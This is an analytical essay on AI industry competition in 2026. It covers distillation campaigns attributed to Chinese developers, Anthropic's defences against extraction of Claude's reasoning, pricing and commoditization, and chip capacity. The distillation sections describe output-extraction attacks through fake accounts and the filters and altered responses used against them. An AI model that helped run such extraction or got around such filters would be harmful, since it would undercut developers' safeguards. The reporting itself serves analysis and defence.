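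Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning entirely. To handle many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own mistakes at large scale, so a follower still needs environments and the compute to run them.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. If that means three to five times, the follower still has a gap of two to three times. At Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, the follower would close the remaining gap in about four to six months, compared with a year for the full tenfold gap. That matches the lag measured in early 2026, but the match may be a coincidence, since the estimate of algorithmic progress may already include some gains from distillation.

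### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. It said the three companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools, and claimed that the rapid progress of such developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

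The number of exchanges does not show how much the companies' models improved. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the number needed to distill R1. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, so we can learn little from Anthropic's figures about how DeepSeek caught up.

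None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In September, Anthropic widened its accusations to nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

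The US government began to respond in April. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised in a memo to share information with American developers and help coordinate their defences. But he also wrote that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

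Three US security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies advised American developers to watch for unusual use, share what they find, and subtly alter responses to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training.

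Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. A spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist over distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill from later that month that would have a federal standards body write voluntary guidance for protecting models.

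### Anthropic's defences

On 12 October Anthropic described new defences, which mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Distillers value this text most because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses an automated filter to block attempts to extract it, and bans or limits repeat offenders.

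Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said its filter mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. These are the company's own figures, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can still learn from Claude's final answers, though less efficiently.

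### How much copying explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Most outside observers of Kimi K3 agreed with the two insiders. Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and thezvi thought it was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Moonshot says its own changes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and K3 was also much larger than earlier open models. The Information reports that K3 came first on one coding leaderboard, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be surprising if K3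 had merely copied one of them, although a model that learns from several others can outperform each of them.

None of these judgements is based on measurement. Soon after K3's release, Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, gave a rough breakdown of what explained its abilities. The essay *America First* cites this breakdown to support the view that Chinese progress depends on American models, but says it is unclear how confident Leech was in his estimates.

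The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a follower would be a year behind without distillation and is six months behind with it. Distillation then accounts for the whole six-month reduction, even if the follower's own pretraining and reinforcement learning produced nearly all of its model's ability.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how much of a developer's performance comes from methods that others don't have. It compared the scores of 809 models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and separated the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own methods. The developers' own methods explained 14–18% of the differences between models. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, so a follower that learned all of a leader's methods would still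 be well behind without more compute.

The frontier result depends on uncertain compute figures. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI used ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the figure would be about 2 × 10²⁶. With that lower figure, compute would explain about three-quarters of the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 in their formula, instead of more than 100%. They found the same general pattern when they left out the models with the most speculative compute figures.

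Their result is also better evidence about copying methods than about distillation. Distillation lets a follower benefit from the compute a leader spent on the teacher model, even if the follower never learns how the leader trained it. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models among a developer's own methods, so a follower's gains from distillation would appear as part of its own secret sauce. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage. The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which distillation has probably helped most.

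### What a slower frontier would do to followers

Whether followers copy or innovate matters most if the leaders slow down. Let v be the frontier's speed in points a year. A follower that only copies is always behind by the delay d between a leader's release and its own. A follower that only innovates starts G points behind and improves at its own speed u, so after t years:

Copying: gap = v × d

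Innovating: gap = G − (u − v) × t

Suppose both followers start six months behind a frontier that gains 15 points a year, a gap of 7.5 points. The copier stays six months behind, and the innovator keeps gaining 15 points a year.

| Frontier's new speed (points a year) | Copier's eventual gap | Time for the innovator to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 points | Never |
| 10 | 5 points | 18 months |
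| 5 | 2.5 points | 9 months |
| 0 | None | 6 months |

If the frontier stops, both followers reach it after six months, and only the innovator goes any further.

Copiers face a minimum lag because they have to wait for a release, collect the model's answers and train on them. Leaders can lengthen it by keeping their best models private or making them harder to distill. MiniMax seems to have worked close to the minimum. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

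*America First* suggests that if followers depend on American models in this way, slowing the development of those models alone might slow progress everywhere. One leading developer could not do this by itself, because followers can switch to copying another developer's models. An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

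Real followers both copy the leaders and make progress on their own. They catch up completely only if the frontier advances more slowly than they could without copying, and nobody has measured how fast they could advance that way.

The defences against distillation introduced in autumn 2026 are a first test of how much copying matters. One source in The Business Times' report said better safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by late November, and another said they had slowed Moonshot too. But new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, which makes the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely, and the sources gave no comparable estimate for losing distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence,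 because Moonshot released it only three weeks after Anthropic announced its defences and had probably done most of the training before the announcement.

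## Do similar models drive prices and profits down?

A follower that catches up gives buyers another supplier, whether it got there by copying or by its own work. If buyers see the two models as interchangeable and can switch freely, either developer can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. The price then falls until it only covers the cost of running the model. A developer's profit is:

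profit = (p − c) × q − F

Here p is the price of a task, c is the cost of running the model on it, q is the number of tasks sold and F is the cost of training. Once p falls to c, the developer loses all of F, however many customers it has. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The result is commoditization, where buyers treat competing models as interchangeable and choose mainly on price.

Open weights push prices down further because any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for R1. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for users who never switched to it.

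A developer with a better model can still earn a margin. Suppose a follower sells at cost, $5 per task, and succeeds 80% of the time, while the leader succeeds 90% of the time. If a failure costs the buyer $500 to fix, the leader's model saves the buyer $50 per task on average, so the buyer will pay up to $55 for it. If a failure costs only $10, the leader can charge at most $6.

### Buyers who moved to cheaper models

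Some American companies have decided that American models aren't worth their higher price. Lindy, a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. According to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 in June, and its founder called the new model ten times cheaper.

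Bloomberg Businessweek reports that another startup, Polsia, cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. But Polsia kept Anthropic's models for work that customers wait for in real time, and its founder said he would use only Anthropic if cost were not a concern.

Businessweek also had seven models each build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but the costs varied widely. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. It cost $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a buyer did not need a Chinese model to get a low price.

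Switching is easiest to see on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. *US firms' growing adoption highlights rising competitiveness of Chinese AI models*, an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, cites CNBC figures on American companies' use of OpenRouter. Chinese models processed 4.5% of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. From early February 2026, the share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%.

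### Buyers who keep paying for the best

These shares overstate the leaders' losses. OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to compare models, and it makes switching unusually easy. It was also growing very fast. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI went from 64% of its tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though their weekly use rose nearly fortyfold.

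Shares of tokens can also differ widely from shares of spending. Taboga cites a mid-2025 study in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would account for about 70% of spending. This is a rough estimate, since prices have changed and some of the other 77% of tokens went to closed models from smaller developers.

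The leaders' revenue from OpenRouter has therefore probably grown a great deal, unless their customers moved mainly to their cheapest models. Investors also expected large profits. Businessweek reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations of $1 trillion as they prepared to go public. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026.

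*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, found that even very large price differences did not move all demand to the cheaper models. Closed models were still used for the more valuable tasks, while open models handled large volumes of cheaper work. The study concludes that the market "has not yet commoditized".

Most models reached the ceiling of the coffee-shop test, so a better model could not stand out. Scores are far apart on *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long, difficult engineering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 41.2% at $52.12 per attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 12.4% at about $1.40, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7% at the same cost. DeepSeek's model was better value only below about $0.33 per attempt.

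Even expensive models are often cheap compared with the person who would otherwise do the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. A model would therefore cost about $30 for a task that costs $1,000 when a person does it. Paying twice as much for a better model is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than three percentage points.

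### Why old capabilities get cheap and new ones do not

Suppose a leading developer sells its best model for $10 per million tokens. A year later, it sells a better model for $10, keeps the old one at $10, and adds a small model that matches the old one for $1. Last year's capability now costs a tenth as much, even though the developer hasn't cut the price of any model and its best model still costs $10.

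The market has worked much like this. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied 21,024 list prices and found that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. New models launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, but buyers got much more capable models for the money.

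Estimates of how fast prices are falling therefore depend on what they follow:

| Source | What the estimate follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Each existing model's list price | 7% |
| Zhu | All models on sale, adjusted for capability | 40% |
| *The Price of Progress* | A fixed level of benchmark performance | 80–90% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | 92% |
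| Epoch AI, earlier study | Cheapest model that matches an earlier model's score | 89–99.9% |

Epoch AI found the widest range in the earlier study because it measured each milestone separately. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions, for example, fell by a factor of 40 a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the overall decline at a factor of 13 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of 5 to 10, but adds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

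Prices have not fallen at the steepest rates across the whole market. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, and its price fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

Followers were not the main cause of the price cuts in 2025. Zhu finds that the capability-adjusted price fell in steps when new models arrived. DeepSeek's R1 accounts for about a third of the February step. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 models account for nearly all of the May step, and its small GPT-5 models for about two-thirds of the September step, the largest. OpenAI may have cut prices partly because of Chinese competition, but this breakdown cannot show whether it did. From January to July 2026, the capability-adjusted price did not measurably fall as Chinese models gained share on OpenRouter.

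A leader's own cheaper models can also undercut its flagship. On *OWE-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% at $87.70 per attempt, while its Sonnet 5.5 scored 39.0% at $38.65.

### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them. Taboga compares list prices with what it cost to run all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index:

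| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests with K3 cost only 29% less. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest of the six. K3 was 57% cheaper than Fable 5 on the index and 76% cheaper in Businessweek's test. The index is the better guide because it covers many tasks instead of one.

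A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. On *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer than half as many tokens as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but it cost more than twice as much per attempt ($234.63 against $105.08) and scored lower.

The price per token can fall over time while the average cost of a task rises. Redwood Research attributes rising costs per task to models taking on longer tasks, not to models becoming more expensive relative to human labour. Zhu could not establish whether the capability-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell, because Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in summer 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times a year covers completed tasks, but it tracks the cheapest way to reach each capability level, and many buyers don't use the cheapest option.

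### What developers sell besides the model

The model is only one part of the service most customers buy. A coding product such as Anthropic's Claude Code also includes software that manages the model's work, connects it to the customer's files and handles errors. Taboga argues that publishing a model's weights does not give others this software or the capacity to serve users. Customers also build up chat histories, permissions and links to other software that are tedious to move. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* predicts that profits will shift towards interfaces and stored context as token prices fall.

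Trust matters most to banks, hospitals and governments, which need a supplier they can hold liable. Chinese developers face another obstacle because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with state intelligence. Open weights partly solve this problem. For example, Polsia ran its MiniMax model on servers in the United States, so it did not have to send its data to China.

Leaders also learn from their customers' corrections and complaints, which rivals cannot buy. How long that advantage lasts depends partly on how well distillation works.

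Share prices after Kimi K3's release fit the view that these other assets protect a company. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Both companies depend heavily on selling models. Alibaba, which also develops leading open models but has large cloud and retail businesses, lost less than 1%. Taboga warns against treating these falls as effects of the release, since other news was moving markets on the same days.

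Something similar happened in the 1990s, when free programs such as Linux threatened companies that sold operating systems. Some sellers lost heavily, but others earned money from support, hosting and products built around the free software. Microsoft eventually offered Linux on its cloud service. Google and OpenAI now release open-weight models, which lets them compete in the low-priced part of the market while charging for related products and services.

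### What Chinese developers' losses show

Chinese developers have gone furthest in selling at low prices, but this has not made them profitable. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Businessweek that none of them had a clear path to profit and that they would lose money for years if they kept their current strategy.

This looks like what Bertrand competition predicts, but some developers may be accepting losses on purpose. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open weights attract users, whose use helps developers improve their models and attract more users. *Part II* of a newsletter series on China's language-model business attributes thin margins to large platforms that bundle and subsidise their models. According to LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China’s AI models really make money*, Chinese companies earn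 mainly from cloud services, project contracts and computing power. Developers with little else to sell cannot afford to give their models away as these companies can.

Even a developer that trails the leaders can charge more for a new model when few others match it. Moonshot, for example, seems to have moved away from very low prices as its models improved. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 at $0.66 per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens. Kimi K3 launched at $3 and $15, more than four times as much.

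### What a brief lead has to earn

A developer that considers building the next frontier model has to compare what it would earn with the model and without it. Let R₁ be its monthly margin with the new model, R₀ its margin if it keeps selling the old one, and L the number of months before followers catch up. If the advantage disappears after that, the new model pays for itself only if:

(R₁ − R₀) × L > F

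Faster followers shorten L, which weakens the incentive to invest. But they also strengthen it by reducing R₀, because the old model soon has cheap substitutes. Suppose the new model costs $3 billion and would earn $1 billion a month. If the old model would still earn $600 million a month, the lead has to last seven and a half months to recover the cost. If competition has reduced the old model's margin to nothing, the lead only has to last three months.

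Leads are often about that short. Open models were about four to six months behind in the first half of 2026. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that open models matched Claude Opus 4.6 on two public tests within one to three months. The leaders catch up with one another even faster. A leader can also replace its product before a follower's release does much damage, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out.

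Brief leads have not discouraged investment so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, a four-month lead costs about $13 billion in compute, though part of this goes to serving customers, who pay enough to cover that part.

Whether such spending pays off depends on how much work the next model can do that existing ones cannot. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The first model to meet that standard could earn a great deal in a few months. If new models add little that customers will pay for, a developer would do better to wait and copy.

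## Does owning more chips still matter when models are alike?

A developer that waits and copies may end up with a model as good as the leader's, but it still needs chips to run it. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Pilz paper on cheaper training, expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he argued that the United States would keep a more important advantage because it had far more computing power in total. Heim compared chips to production lines. A factory with one line can make the same product as a factory with ten, but it makes fewer units and can try fewer new designs.

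Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why the compute needed to run a model matters more when the model reasons at length. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can produce only 1% as many answers.

A developer with spare chips can run more copies of its model, let each copy think longer, serve more users or run more experiments. It has to divide the chips among these uses, and the returns to each diminish at different rates.

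### More copies

Suppose two developers have the same model, but the leader has ten times as many chips. If the follower can run 1,000 copies, the leader can run 10,000. Given 10,000 separate one-hour tasks, the leader finishes in an hour and the follower in ten. The leader gains much less if each step depends on the one before, because the extra copies can't start a step until the previous one is done. Extra copies also add less value if developers do the most valuable tasks first.

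Copies can also attempt the same task many times. Suppose one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, attempts are independent, and software can recognise a right answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each independent attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40% with 10 attempts and 99% with 100. A leader that can run 100 attempts is therefore much more likely to succeed than a follower that can run only 10, even if their models are identical. But if the follower can run 100, the leader's 1,000 attempts add less than one percentage point.

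Real attempts aren't independent, because every copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge. If the first ten attempts fail, the task is probably harder than average for the model, and the next ten will probably fail too. The table shows three imaginary sets of tasks, each with an average success rate of 5% per attempt.

| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% success rate | Half the tasks have a 10% rate, the rest 0% | A tenth of the tasks have a 50% rate, the rest 0% |
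|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

In the last column, a developer that can afford 100 attempts solves no more tasks than one that can afford 10.

Benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, so success rises more slowly than the simple calculation implies. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that found a good fit with this formula, where a and b are negative constants:

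log(share of questions solved) = a × kᵇ

If a is −3 and b is −0.3, for example, the success rate rises from 5% with one attempt to 22% with 10 and 47% with 100. Having ten times as many chips still helps, but each further tenfold increase eventually adds less.

The checker also limits how much extra attempts help. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. When 5% of attempts are right, 84% of the answers it accepts are right. When only one attempt in a thousand is right, that falls to 9%. More attempts then mostly add wrong answers that pass the check, and someone has to sort through them. Repeated attempts therefore work best in areas such as programming and formal mathematics, where checks can be strict and easy to run.

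### Longer thinking

The leader could instead run as many copies as the follower and give each one ten times as much compute per task. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that this is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, though the underlying estimates range from about threefold to tenfold. Two developers with identical models can therefore offer products of different quality.

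AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played much better when it searched through possible moves before choosing one. Search raised the same model's Elo rating from 3,055, about the level of a human professional, to an estimated 5,185. Go suits this approach unusually well because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result.

Ord expects extra inference compute to help most with tasks that take people a long time or have answers that software can check, and much less with tasks that people do by intuition. He also notes that many methods plateau, after which more inference compute does nothing. At that point, the leader can't benefit from using its extra chips this way until researchers find a better method, and the follower can use that method too once it learns it.

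Longer thinking also raises the cost of each answer. Ord points out that the first AI systems able to do a person's job might cost more to run than the person's wages. A developer with ten times as many chips as a rival could run ten times as many of these systems, but neither would gain much from replacing workers until the cost fell.

### More users

Serving users brings the steadiest returns, as long as customers are waiting. Whether demand exceeds supply is hard to measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

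How fast the chips can generate text depends mostly on how much text the model has to process first. They could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contains 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contains 128,000, as can happen when an agent works on a large program.

Epoch AI estimated that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The world could meet this demand if requests were short, but not necessarily if they were long. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so a shortage seemed close. Anthropic had already cut users' quotas at peak hours.

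These estimates are rough. The demand figures combine large and small models, and one assumes that all software engineers who use AI daily would use it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta. Better efficiency could also let smaller models take over much of the work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes analyses of this kind as informal and as their authors' views.

Supply may also be growing more slowly than the estimate assumed. In October, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow just as fast.

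During a shortage, a developer with ten times the chips can serve roughly ten times as many customers with the same model. Its revenue advantage may be smaller if it has to cut prices to attract them, and that advantage shrinks further once everyone who wants the model can get it.

### More experiments

Leading developers use a large part of their chips for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and the rest to serve users.

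A developer with ten times the research compute can test ten times as many ideas at the same scale. If one idea in 20 works, a follower that tests 10 finds half an improvement on average, while a leader that tests 100 finds five. A developer can often combine several improvements, whereas if it uses its chips to attempt one task repeatedly, a second right answer adds nothing. Returns still fall as researchers run out of promising ideas, and followers eventually learn many of the results.

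The effect could be larger if AI does the research itself. More copies of a model would then help produce a better one, which would do better research, and so on. Two developers that started with equal models would not stay equal if one could run ten times as many AI researchers.

AlphaGo Zero improved itself in a simpler way. Its model searched for good moves, and DeepMind then trained it to choose similar moves without searching. The improved model searched again and found still better moves. Within 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. Its progress levelled off after 40 days. Ord considers it unclear whether the same approach would take language models as far.

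OpenAI's rising success rates on research tasks and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggest that AI agents became more useful in research in 2026. Neither shows how much a developer gains from running more agents. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work in November, they still fell short of what it expects of an employee.

A developer with more chips can run more agents, but extra agents speed up only the work they can divide among themselves. Suppose half of a 100-day project is work of this kind, and the other half is waiting for training runs and human decisions. Ten times as many agents would cut the project to 55 days at best. If agents could divide 90% of the work, the project could be as short as 19 days. The developer could use some of its extra chips to shorten the training runs, but that would leave fewer for agents.

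The record of the leading American developers also suggests that the number of chips a developer has doesn't determine whether it leads. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it led Artificial Analysis's index by late November 2026. This is weak evidence about a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips, because the gap was far smaller than tenfold and Anthropic added a great deal of compute between those dates.

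### Who has the chips

To compare different chips, researchers convert them to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which began shipping in 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 600,000.

China as a whole had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone. This total follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 by then, roughly a third of China's compute. The smuggled amount could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is uncertain too.

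Estimates of the gap between the two countries depend on what they count:

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's chart of total compute, 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of where AI compute has gone since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's and Huawei's chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 |

Heim wrote that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, but his chart implies a ratio closer to six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. It also reports that their share has fallen over time.

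None of these shares includes all the chips that Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, for example, leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. The American total can also mislead, because Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

The last row of the table compares companies, not countries. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips but not its only one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its lead in total computing power is far larger than its lead in number of chips. Even using the estimates most favorable to Huawei, Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

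Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese factories make more of this memory, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors will become the larger problem.

*China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia will make more in 2027, but its output would have to grow about eightfold in a year for the two claims to agree. A larger gap supports CFR's case for keeping export controls, though both estimates put Huawei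 far behind.

### Shortages at Chinese developers

Chinese developers have had trouble serving their users since at least 2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections. A few days after launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a new model to avoid similar problems.

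A year later, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it released Kimi K3. According to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026), demand had nearly reached the company's capacity, and many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that Moonshot would probably need to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of people a month.

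Export controls may not be the main reason for the pause. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AP (2026) that Moonshot clearly lacked enough chips for the surge but had more likely failed to foresee K3's popularity. Any developer can run short after a successful launch, and Anthropic was rationing its service too.

K3's large size and long answers made the shortage worse, because both reduce the number of customers Moonshot can serve with its chips.

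Chinese developers are short of chips for training as well. Moonshot rents most of its training compute overseas where it can. The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that capacity available in China could not replace this compute. If Moonshot lost its overseas access completely, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 but may now need until early 2027 or later.

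These reports fit Heim's view that a shortage of chips is easier to overcome for one training run than for everything else a developer wants to do. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in under two months, but running a popular model takes chips for as long as people use it.

### How long the advantage lasts

Better software helps both developers run models, just as it helps both train them, so the leader keeps ten times the follower's capacity. But if the follower's capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the world, it will reach the leader's current capacity in about 1.9 years. In the example with a 5% success rate, the follower could then make 100 attempts instead of 10, enough to solve the task almost every time, so the leader's larger capacity would hardly matter for that task.

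A follower narrows the leader's advantage in total capacity only if it finds improvements that the leader doesn't have. Z.ai may have tried this with GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it released while GLM-5.5 was delayed. The Standard reports Z.ai's claim that a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Cheaper chips could help followers more with running models than with training them. How fast a model writes an answer depends mainly on how quickly the chip can read the model from memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Ascend 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, if the 950DT sells for about $20,000 and the B300 for $40,000. The B300 offers about 3.4 times as much processing speed per dollar. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so a competitive price won't solve its chip shortage.

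A developer can also serve users with weaker chips spread across many smaller sites. Large training runs, by contrast, benefit greatly from a single, tightly connected data centre. Heim estimated that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s.

A Chinese developer without enough chips can also publish its model's weights and let companies elsewhere run it. The model then reaches many more people than the developer's own chips could serve, although the developer may earn little from them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the popularity of Chinese models as evidence against relying on chip restrictions, noting that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese.

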